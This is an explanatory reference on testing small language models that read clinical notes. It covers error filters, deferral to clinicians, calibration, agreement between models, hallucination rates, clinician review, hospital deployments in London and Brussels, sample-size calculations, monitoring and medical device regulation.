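A filter needs more than high sensitivity to be useful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes contain an error. The filter should be compared with a clinician who reads as many notes as it flags, but chosen at random. GPT-5 mini's sensitivity (about 62%) and specificity (about 76%) are estimated from its published scores on MEDEC.

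| Model | Notes flagged | Errors in the flagged notes | Errors in as many random notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 929 | 47 | 46 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 496 | 35 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | about 260 | 31 | 13 |

Gemma 3-4B finds 94% of the errors but flags 93% of the notes, so clinicians who read only the flagged notes would catch barely more errors than if they read the same number of notes chosen at random. The flags would be just as uninformative if errors were more common. If 30% of all notes contained an error, about 30% of the flagged notes would contain one.

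Qwen 3-32B does better than reading notes at random, but 461 of its 496 flags would be false alarms. It would also clear 15 notes that contain an error. If clinicians read the cleared notes less carefully, they could miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

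## Sending doubtful answers to a clinician

A filter that flags half of all notes leaves clinicians with a lot of reading. A hospital could instead have a model read the notes and a clinician check only the answers most likely to be wrong. This helps only if software can identify the doubtful answers and the clinician corrects the errors among them.

*A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The system processes kidney biopsy reports on a standard hospital laptop with 16 GB of memory and no graphics card.

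### Nine questions about a kidney biopsy

A model answers nine questions about each report, such as how many glomeruli (the kidney's filters) the sample contains, whether the kidney is a transplant, and what the final diagnosis is. The team labelled 400 of 2,111 reports and tested four small models, one in two compressed versions.

The prompts offered two kinds of help, guidelines and examples. The guidelines were written rules for each question, which the team refined in three meetings with clinicians. For example, if a report mentions neither the cortex nor the medulla (the outer and inner parts of the kidney), the model should assume that the sample contains cortex. The examples were two invented reports with their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

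| Model | Neither | Guidelines only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 75.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45.5 | 64.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion, 8-bit | 73.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 71.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion, 4-bit | 74.5 | 81.8 | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 67.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

Guidelines alone raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points. Examples alone raised it by 6 to 38 points in four of five cases and lowered it by 10 in the other. Using both was never more accurate than using the better one alone.

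Much of this is due to the format of the answers. Llama produced output that the program could not read for 210 of the 400 reports without examples, but for only one with them. If unreadable reports scored zero and the rest scored 83%, Llama would have scored about 40% without examples, so better formatting could explain its entire 38-point gain.

The Phi models failed differently. When given both guidelines and examples, each worked normally for more than 300 reports and then wrote nonsense for the rest, possibly because the laptop ran out of memory. Judging by the 8-bit version's total score, its accuracy before it failed may have been as high as 89%, which is better than Gemma's best. Guidelines and examples might therefore work well together on a better computer.

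Gemma's 84.3% accuracy meets the 80% target the team had set with a clinician, but it still means an average of 1.4 wrong answers per report. Some questions are also easy to get right without reading the report. The number of partly scarred glomeruli was zero in 359 of the 400 reports, so a program that always answered "zero" would be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for Gemma.

Keyword rules did better than Gemma on four of the nine questions. Using the rules for those four and Gemma for the other five would have given 88%. That figure is optimistic because it depends on choosing the better method for each question after seeing the test results. The team had also used 100 of the 400 reports to develop the guidelines.

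### Accepting the surest answers first

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of letting a program decline to answer to a 1970 paper by Chow, which weighed the cost of an error against the cost of rejecting a case. The usual method today has four steps:

1. Give each answer a confidence score. This can be the probability the model assigns to the answer, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, or the level of agreement between several models.
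2. Rank the answers by confidence.
3. Accept those above a threshold and send the rest to a clinician.
4. Plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted, known as coverage, for every possible threshold.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Model's confidence | Answers | Correct | Share accepted down to this row | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
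| 99% | 400 | 388 (97%) | 40% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 70% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 90% | 10.2% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100% | 14.2% |

If the hospital can tolerate an error rate of 6%, it can accept 70% of the answers and send the other 300 to a clinician. It needs labelled notes to find the threshold for accepting an answer and, as in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), separate labelled notes to test that threshold.

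A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct, but in the example only 75% are. A hospital that trusted these confidence scores and accepted every answer scored at 90% or higher would expect about 4% of those answers to be wrong, but 10% would be. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. In the example it is 8.3 points.

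Recalibration would replace 99% with 97%, 95% with 90%, and so on. The numbers would then be accurate, but the answers would stay in the same order, so the hospital would still have to send 300 of them to a clinician to get the error rate down to 6%.

*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) tested PubMedBERT, a small biomedical encoder, on medical exam questions and found that better calibration hardly changed the curve of errors against coverage (the share of questions the model answers). Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, cut the calibration error from 25.5 to 8.1 points, and the paper's own method cut it to 2.3. With a confidence threshold of 70%, the original model deferred 46% of the questions and caught about 55% of its errors. With the new method, it deferred 90% and caught at least 97%. Deferring the same shares at random would have caught 46% and 90% of the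 errors, so the model's confidence only weakly predicted its errors.

Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration on rare conditions, according to research cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026).

Deferral also improves accuracy only if whoever receives the deferred answers is better at them than the small model. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the small model was right 92.7% of the time and Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, 87.5%. Handing the small model's least confident 10% of answers to Gemma raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, but handing over half lowered it to 87.7%.

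### When both models make the same mistake

The London system relies on agreement between two models instead of confidence scores. It gives both Gemma and Llama guidelines and examples, compares their answers, and flags a report for a clinician if the answers differ on at least three of the nine questions.

In the study by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, two models agreed on 78% of answers, and 18% of those shared answers were wrong. The researchers report that 64% of answers needed no review because there was consensus, but this counts only answers where both models also matched the reference standard. A new report has no reference standard, so software can check only whether the models agree.

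Even these figures are unreliable, because a third model with 1 billion parameters judged whether two diagnoses, or two descriptions of long-term damage, meant the same thing. It sometimes matched both models' answers to the label but not to each other. Gemma got 7% of the diagnoses right by this method, compared with 88.5% when scored on its own.

The yes-or-no questions don't need a judge. For the question of whether the kidney was a transplant, the published figures imply these counts:

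| | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma right | 279 | 16 |
| Gemma wrong | 15 | 90 |

Gemma and Llama agreed on 369 reports, and 90 of those answers (24%) were wrong. Gemma was wrong on 26% of all reports, so agreement with Llama barely raises the chance that its answer is right. A clinician who settled all 31 disagreements would correct only 15 of Gemma's 105 errors. If the two models made errors independently, they would both be wrong on about 28 reports instead of 90. Across all four yes-or-no questions, Llama also made two thirds of Gemma's errors.

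One likely reason is that both models had the same prompt, so an unclear or mistaken rule would affect both. The guidelines treat any mention of infiltrating white blood cells as a sign of a transplant, but an inflamed kidney that is not a transplant can contain them too. The team's spreadsheet of guidelines also wrongly describes the cortex as the inside of the kidney and the medulla as the outside. The example prompt rule leaves this description out, so the error may not have affected the models' answers.

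Some of the 90 shared errors may instead be wrong labels. Keyword rules based on the same guidelines matched the labels on 85% of reports, compared with 74% for each model. We would expect this gap if the annotators had applied the transplant rule literally and the models had not. A clinician should therefore also review a sample of the answers on which the models agree. The team did not report how often the keyword rules and Gemma were both wrong, so it is unclear whether comparing those two would reveal more errors.

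It is unclear how much work the system saves. Running both models on all 2,111 reports would take about 42 hours on one laptop, but the study did not measure clinicians' time or give the number of reports the rule would flag. The models differed on an average of about two answers per report, so a clinician who settled every difference would probably have to open most reports. Flagging only reports with three or more differences saves work by leaving the differences in other reports unresolved.

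### Counting errors in generated text

A text can be summarised correctly in more than one way, so reviewers have to compare each summary with its source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues did this for 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations.

Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for hallucinations and every sentence of its transcript for omissions. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The team then graded the possible harm from major errors on a five-level scale, based on how severe the injury could be and whether it could affect more than one patient.

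| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A single hallucination is more likely to be major than a single omission, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

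Changes to the prompt had large effects. One new prompt told the model to include important negative findings and to write "unknown" where a problem's status was missing, among other changes. Major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. A prompt that had the model list the facts before writing the note led to 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for a prompt without this step. These results are weak evidence about other consultations, because every experiment used the same 25 transcripts. The authors also work for TORTUS, whose product writes such notes.

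Error rates from different studies can be hard to compare. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 42% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and omissions in 47%. These are rates per summary, while the 1.5% hallucination rate from Asgari and colleagues is per sentence. Their notes had about 29 sentences each, so if hallucinations occurred at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and some of that range may come from differences in what the studies counted.

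Most of the errors Williams and colleagues found were minor, with an average potential harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. In the worst hallucination, the model attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the real diagnosis was migraine. It had filled in a detail that the anonymisation software had removed. About a third of the hallucinations arose this way, and these would be less likely in a hospital that used its original notes.

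Small models can do badly even after fine-tuning. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covered reports on removing clots from the brain's arteries, four models, including Mistral-7B and its medical version, BioMistral-7B, had hallucination rates of 23 to 25%. Errors about the side of the body made up 45% of the hallucinations, and errors about which vessel was reopened made up 31%.

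### Automatic checks against the record

A simple program could catch some of these errors by searching the source report for every side, vessel, drug and number in the summary. It would flag a vessel that the report never mentions, but would miss a wrong side if the report mentions that side in another context.

The study of clot removal suggests giving each generated statement a confidence score, then flagging or removing those with low scores. Flagging is safer, because nobody can see when a true statement has been removed.

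A small model could also compare each statement's meaning with the source, but the London results are discouraging. The judge with 1 billion parameters was wrong on 28 of 300 test pairs of phrases. Its mistakes included confusing acute with chronic transplant rejection. In a separate check, swapping the order of the two phrases changed its answer for 6% of pairs.

If a checker wrongly flagged the same share (9%) of supported sentences in notes like those of Asgari and colleagues, it would raise about 2.6 false alarms per note, while the average note contains 0.4 hallucinations. Even if it caught every hallucination, about six out of seven flags would be false. Comparing two phrases is a different task from checking a sentence against a record, so a hospital would need to measure the false alarm rate on its own notes.

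### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Human checking can work well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv preprint, October 2026), a randomised trial, suggests that the success of clinician review depends on the type of error. The trial assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled by staff from a template or drafted by an open model on the hospital's own hardware. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

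| | Number in the drafts | Doctors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they did not simply approve whatever the model wrote. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. An invented fact may surprise a doctor who has just seen the patient, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look normal. In the surgical note at the start of this reference, for example, a model could expand the "RA" in "sat 91 RA" as rheumatoid arthritis instead of room air. The patient does have rheumatoid arthritis, so the mistake would be easy to miss, but the note would no longer show that she was breathing room air when her oxygen saturation was 91%. Showing the original abbreviation beside its expansion might help doctors catch such mistakes.

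Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential. With 58 AI-assisted records, the true share containing a seriously consequential discrepancy could still be as high as about 5%.

Doctors also did poorly in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports in a summary that the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. This appears to be the study of planted errors that Fox and colleagues cite, so it should not count as separate evidence.

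The quality of review can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In the example with 1,000 answers, the hospital accepts 700, which contain 42 errors, and sends the other 300, which contain 100 errors, to a clinician. If the clinician corrects 82% of the errors in those 300 answers, 60 errors remain in total. If the clinician corrects only 27%, 115 remain, compared with 142 without review. These totals assume that the clinician never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

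Telling clinicians that a model declined to answer may make their judgement worse. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who received this message missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. A hospital testing a deferral system should therefore compare the final decisions of clinicians who use it with those of clinicians working without a model.

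Review doesn't always save time either. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial with 17 doctors in Kyoto, editing an AI draft of a discharge summary took 59 seconds less than writing one from scratch. The confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost.

Editing can also remove useful information. In a South Korean study reported by JUCM, an urgent care journal, discharge notes scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness when doctors wrote them by hand, 4.23 when doctors edited an AI draft, and 4.34 when the AI draft was left unedited.

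## What to test before a hospital relies on a small model

A hospital has to test a model on the hospital's own notes and with its own staff, because the model's errors depend on the notes it reads and the harm from those errors depends on who checks its answers. Hospitals in London and Brussels already use models to read notes. Their published accounts describe careful preparation but contain little evidence of how accurate the models were after launch.

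### The MedCAT classifiers in London

MedCAT is free software that finds clinical terms in notes and links each one to a code in a standard dictionary. It works with CogStack, a patient-record search platform running at three London hospital trusts, according to *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers*. Separate classifiers then decide whether the condition is present, whose it is and when it occurred, because "diabetes" in a note may describe the patient's mother or a disease the doctor has ruled out.

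In *A Framework for Flexible Extraction of Clinical Event Contextual Properties* (2025), Agarwal, Searle and colleagues tested such classifiers on 1,800 documents from 14 labelling projects at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals. They fine-tuned BERT and gave Llama 3.1 8B nine worked examples per task. The table shows sensitivity in per cent.

| What the note says about the condition | Mentions | BERT | Llama |
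|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 7,430 | 90 | 97 |
| Absent | 578 | 87 | 60 |
| Hypothetical | 978 | 84 | 3 |
| The patient's own | 7,908 | 95 | 75 |
| A relative's | 75 | 94 | 90 |
| Neither | 1,002 | 89 | 5 |
| Recent | 7,771 | 89 | 90 |
| Past | 733 | 84 | 10 |
| Future | 484 | 86 | 36 |

Llama missed most of the rarer categories, but the prompts may be part of the reason. The published example gives "patient" as the default answer and describes the "neither" category only as "not applicable". The Llama version also misspells two of the three markers that open a new part of the prompt.

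BERT's 94% sensitivity for relatives is uncertain because the collection has only 75 such mentions, and the paper doesn't give the size of the test set. If the team held back a fifth of the data for testing, the test set had about 15 such mentions, and the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

The test set also seems to have had a different mix of mentions from the full collection. BERT misclassified 5% of the patients' own conditions. In the full collection, that would be about 395 mentions, each falsely assigned to one of the two rarer categories. With that many false labels, the macro F1 for this task could not exceed about 91%, but the paper reports 93%. The test set may have contained more of the rare mentions, or the scores may be averages over projects. Either way, precision on everyday notes is probably lower than the scores suggest. If BERT labelled 1% of the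 patients' own conditions as a relative's, it would add 79 false labels to about 70 correct ones. One project at the hospital relies on this label to find relatives of military personnel.

The hospital also uses the classifiers to find patients at high risk of chronic kidney disease and to audit a group of cancer drugs. Agarwal and colleagues don't report a trial run on live notes, any checks after launch, or scores by department.

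### From a test set to live notes

There is more evidence on MiADE, a MedCAT system at University College London Hospitals. When a clinician saves a note, MiADE suggests diagnosis codes and the clinician chooses which to add to the record. The evidence is useful for planning how to launch such a system, but not for judging how well language models perform, because MiADE uses a dictionary and neural networks smaller than BERT.

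For *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025), two people independently labelled 50 random discharge summaries, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Test | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find the diagnoses mentioned | 83% | 85% |
| Find them and decide which to suggest | 65% | 75% |

The second row matters more to clinicians because it includes the decision on whether a diagnosis is confirmed and relevant. Errors at the two steps compound. About 83% of the diagnoses found were correct, and 81% of the correct ones that passed the second step should have passed. Together these give a precision of about 67%, close to the measured 65%. A hospital should therefore test the whole system as well as its parts.

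Before launch, clinicians and engineers met to list what could go wrong, including software crashes and doctors accepting suggestions without checking them. The hospital's safety committee reviewed the resulting safety case. The team used the system for 12 days before opening it to other volunteers in February 2024, with a limit of 100 users.

*Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (McErlean, Ross and colleagues, 2026) followed the launch for a year. Of 85 clinicians who signed up, 24 used the system. At first they accepted 23% of its suggestions. After a focus group, the team restricted MiADE to diagnoses under a relevant heading, and acceptance rose to 74%. The acceptance rate roughly measures precision, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses the system missed, and the restriction may have increased that number. MiADE doesn't keep the text it reads, so the team could not measure its accuracy in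 live use.

An average of 5.6 clinicians used MiADE each week during the first five weeks, and 1.4 after that. In an earlier simulation, it cut the time to enter ten diagnoses from 132 seconds to 14. But the simulated notes used the dictionary's exact terms, and clinicians in the live study felt MiADE added time.

Clinicians recorded about 24% more diagnoses per outpatient visit after MiADE's launch, but MiADE probably doesn't explain much of the increase. The average rose from 0.81 to 1.03 diagnoses per visit among clinicians who used it, and by almost the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.81, among those who had access but never used it. Without data on the non-users, the hospital could easily have credited the software with the whole increase.

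### The Brussels assistant

Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a much larger model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, on its own $400,000 server. The model answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and lists the documents it used. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes its launch.

The preparation covered privacy, security and access in detail. Doctors from several specialties helped design the assistant and reviewed it in a one-hour session before launch. Before changing the model, the hospital runs a medical exam benchmark and its own standard tasks, then has selected doctors try the new version. But the paper reports no accuracy figures on local notes, because its aim was to study whether doctors would use the assistant.

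| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 month | 5 months |
| Users | 28 doctors | 1,028 doctors, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 (5.8% of answers) | 190 (under 1%) |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

User ratings from the pilot can't show how often the assistant was wrong. Users reported one hallucination in 815 answers, but they rated only 47 of those answers. The ratings are also unreliable. The reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not in the record. Another user rated an answer positively but complained that it had left out the measurements from an eye operation.

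Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary feedback is not enough and suggest checking random samples of conversations. If reviewers checked 300 random answers and found no serious errors, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1%. The workload would be manageable, since 300 answers is about 1.5% of those given in the five months and only 110 more than users rated.

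### A procedure in five stages

A hospital can find most problems before a model affects a patient. Each stage below exposes the model to more of the hospital's real work, and the hospital should move to the next stage only if the results are good enough.

| Stage | What the hospital does | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Writes down what counts as a case, what each error costs and what score is good enough | Keyword rules already do the job |
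| 2. Test on local notes | Scores the model on random notes that two people have labelled | The model misses too much overall or in one department |
| 3. Run silently | Lets the model read live notes without showing anyone its answers | Notes go missing, or the output changes unexpectedly |
| 4. Pilot with review | Shows answers to a few clinicians, who check each one | Clinicians miss the errors or stop using the tool |
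| 5. Monitor | Checks random answers and retests after every change | Performance falls below the agreed level |

How much an error matters depends on the task. The model described earlier flags 670 of 10,000 notes and finds 180 of the 200 cases. If a nurse needs five minutes to check a chart, they would spend about 19 minutes per case found using the model's flags, compared with about 250 minutes reading charts at random.

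For a research registry, a model like this may be good enough, since the registry can report that it probably undercounts by about 10%. For a ward alert about blood clots, the 20 missed patients matter much more, especially if staff assume that no alert means no clot. The hospital should set a separate limit for each kind of error before it sees the results, because afterwards it could be tempted to accept whatever score the model got.

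### How many notes to read

The number of true cases limits how precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity. For a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number needed is:

true cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

Here s is the expected sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 139 cases. If 2% of notes contain the finding, the hospital has to read about 6,950 randomly chosen notes to find that many cases.

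| Expected sensitivity | Margin, points | True cases | Random notes at 2% prevalence | Random notes at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35 | 1,750 | 350 |
| 90% | 5 | 139 | 6,950 | 1,390 |
| 90% | 3 | 385 | 19,250 | 3,850 |
| 80% | 5 | 246 | 12,300 | 2,460 |

These are averages, so about half of all random samples of 6,950 notes would contain fewer than 139 cases.

Precision takes much less work to measure because reviewers read only the notes that the model flags. At a precision of 27%, reviewing about 300 flagged notes gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

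Even if the hospital reads all 670 flagged notes in the example, it still has to sample the 9,330 unflagged ones. Only 20 of the unflagged notes are missed cases, so the hospital would have to read about 5,800 of them to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points.

Diagnosis codes or a complication register can supply true cases faster. But those cases may be the ones doctors documented most clearly, which would make the model's sensitivity look too high. A compromise is to use codes and keyword rules to find notes that probably contain a missed case, read all of those, and read a random sample of the rest.

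The arithmetic also assumes that every note is independent, but notes by one author tend to produce similar errors. The required sample then grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (notes per author − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how alike the model's results are on notes by the same author. With ten true cases per author and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test needs 264 true cases instead of 139. The same applies to several notes about one patient. A hospital should therefore spread its sample over many authors and use one note per patient.

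### When the model makes no errors

Mistral Small translated 20 letters in Lausanne without a hallucination, which puts the upper limit on its hallucination rate at 14%. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in 20 letters would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of letters gives a quick estimate of the limit, here 15%.

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, a hospital needs to check 59 letters and find no errors. The number of letters rises to 299 for a limit of 1%, and to 2,995 for 0.1%. A small pilot can therefore show that a common error has become less common, but not that a rare and dangerous one is absent.

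### Testing by author, department and period

Measuring sensitivity to within 10 percentage points in each of eight departments would take 280 true cases in total. Few hospitals could label the 14,000 notes needed to find that many cases at 2% prevalence.

Looking only for serious failures takes less work. Suppose the hospital collects 20 true cases from each department and investigates any department where the model finds fewer than 15. In a single department, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 60% would fail it 87% of the time. If the sensitivity were 90% in all eight departments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 9%. The test needs 160 cases in total, not many more than the 139 for the overall estimate.

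The same method works for groups of note writers, such as trainees and consultants, and for different kinds of notes. The sample should also include notes from different periods, including some written after the hospital last changed its prompts, templates or training data.

MedCAT's usual workflow already includes some of this testing. According to *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (2020), clinical experts check and correct the model on a random sample of the hospital's documents before it processes the rest. *Racial and ethnic disparities in aortic stenosis within a universal healthcare system* reports a check of more than 5,600 labels in over 265 documents at King's College Hospital. A single expert checked them all. Each document contained about 21 labels on average, so the labels provide less independent evidence than labels from 5,600 separate notes would.

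Random notes should make up most of the test, but some deliberate changes are useful too:

- Ask the same question in several ways. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of local models, lists consistent answers to reworded questions among the requirements for clinical use.
- Test the compressed version that the hospital will actually run.
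- For error detection, include pairs of notes with and without an error.
- Count unreadable or unfinished answers as failures, and report them separately, since a change of format may fix them.

### The silent run and the pilot

A labelled test set can't show whether the right notes reach the model. In Brussels, the assistant's launch icon was missing for some patients during the first week, and the software sometimes failed to retrieve documents. Users also complained about missing pathology results, which the hospital's system had not indexed correctly. Neither published account describes a silent run, which could have revealed the retrieval and indexing faults before doctors relied on the answers.

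During a silent run, the hospital should compare the number of notes written with the number the model processed, and record how long each note took to process. It should also track the share of notes the model flags. If a hospital writes 2,000 notes a week and the model normally flags 6.7% of them, it should expect 134 flags a week. Chance alone would rarely produce a count outside roughly 100 to 168. The cause of such a count could be a fault, a new template or a real change in patients.

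The silent run should last long enough to include weekends and at least one change of junior doctors. At 2,000 notes a week and 2% prevalence, 139 true cases take about three and a half weeks to occur. Staff will probably need longer than that to label the notes. If the model finds something that requires urgent treatment, the hospital needs a plan for telling the patient's doctor, even though the run is meant to be silent.

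The pilot then tests the clinician and the model together, so the hospital should count the errors that remain after review. The pilot also needs a comparison group, as the MiADE results show. The hospital could launch the model in randomly chosen departments first and use the others for comparison until they start using it too.

### Monitoring and retesting

Monitoring sensitivity every week would require staff to review too many notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital needs about 69 true cases, which means reviewing about 3,450 random notes at 2% prevalence. Detecting a fall in precision from 27% to 17% takes only about 110 flagged notes. A practical schedule is to check a random sample of flagged notes every month and repeat the search for missed cases once or twice a year.

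Other warning signs can appear during routine use, such as more unreadable answers, slower processing or a sudden change in how often clinicians accept suggestions. But these signs don't measure accuracy directly. For example, clinicians who trust a model too much may accept more of its suggestions even as it gets worse.

Monitoring also requires the hospital to keep some of the text. To protect patients' privacy, MiADE discarded its notes, and the Brussels team avoided reading the assistant's answers when it analysed usage. A hospital could store a small random sample of inputs and outputs in a secure system, restrict who can read it and delete it after review.

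The hospital should test the system again whenever the model, its compression, the prompt or the note templates change, and when the system is extended to another department. It should run the old and new versions on the same notes, because this removes much of the variation caused by some cases being harder than others. Small losses are still hard to detect. Suppose 8% of true cases are found only by the old version and 3% only by the new one. The hospital would need about 340 true cases for an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point drop.

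If staff retest the model on the same notes many times, they may gradually adjust the prompt to suit those notes. The hospital should keep some labelled notes for final tests only and add new ones each year.

Hospitals can also learn from errors elsewhere. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has begun collecting reports of AI errors from healthcare providers. These reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but like the ratings in Brussels, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

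### What a published test should report

Two reporting guidelines are useful when a hospital reads a study or writes up its own. They list what researchers should disclose but don't set a passing score.

TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a reporting checklist for studies that develop or test language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Researchers should state the exact model and version, the prompts and settings, where the data came from, how it was labelled and how well the labellers agreed. They should also report how the model's training data might overlap with the test data, and how much human oversight the intended use involves. Publishing the prompts might have explained why Meditron-7B scored zero for finding sections.

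DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of AI decision support with real clinicians and patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how the tool fits into their work, and any changes made to the tool during the study. They should also report errors, harm to patients, how often users followed the advice, and whether use of the tool changed as users gained experience. McErlean and colleagues report much of this for MiADE, including the change to the filter and the decline in use.

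### Which uses count as medical devices

Whether medical device rules apply to a system depends mainly on its purpose, not its number of parameters. The same model may be exempt when used to count patients for research but regulated when used to recommend which patients a doctor should treat.

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption comes from a 2016 law, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation. The software has to meet four conditions:

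1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is a good reason to show the sentence that led to each flag, because a doctor would find it hard to check a score without an explanation.

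The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the third condition in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The new guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Software that predicts imminent events is still a device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, so an alert that a patient may be about to deteriorate would probably need FDA review.

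The FDA has no separate rules for generative models yet. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper under which risk would depend on how strongly the software directs a decision or acts by itself, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). The agency took comments until October 19, 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

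In the European Union, software is generally a medical device if it processes a patient's data for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Simple search and storage don't count. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before a company can sell it.

Hospitals that build their own tools can avoid that assessment. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make and use a device internally if, among other conditions, it has a quality management system, reviews experience from clinical use and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital can't pass the device on to another organisation. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian authorities of its assistant under this article and classified it as class IIa.

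The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It treats a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. Devices that hospitals make for themselves don't need that assessment, so they may fall outside this category, but Saint-Luc chose to follow the requirements anyway. The requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most direct high-risk requirements. A hospital should check the current text before planning around these dates.

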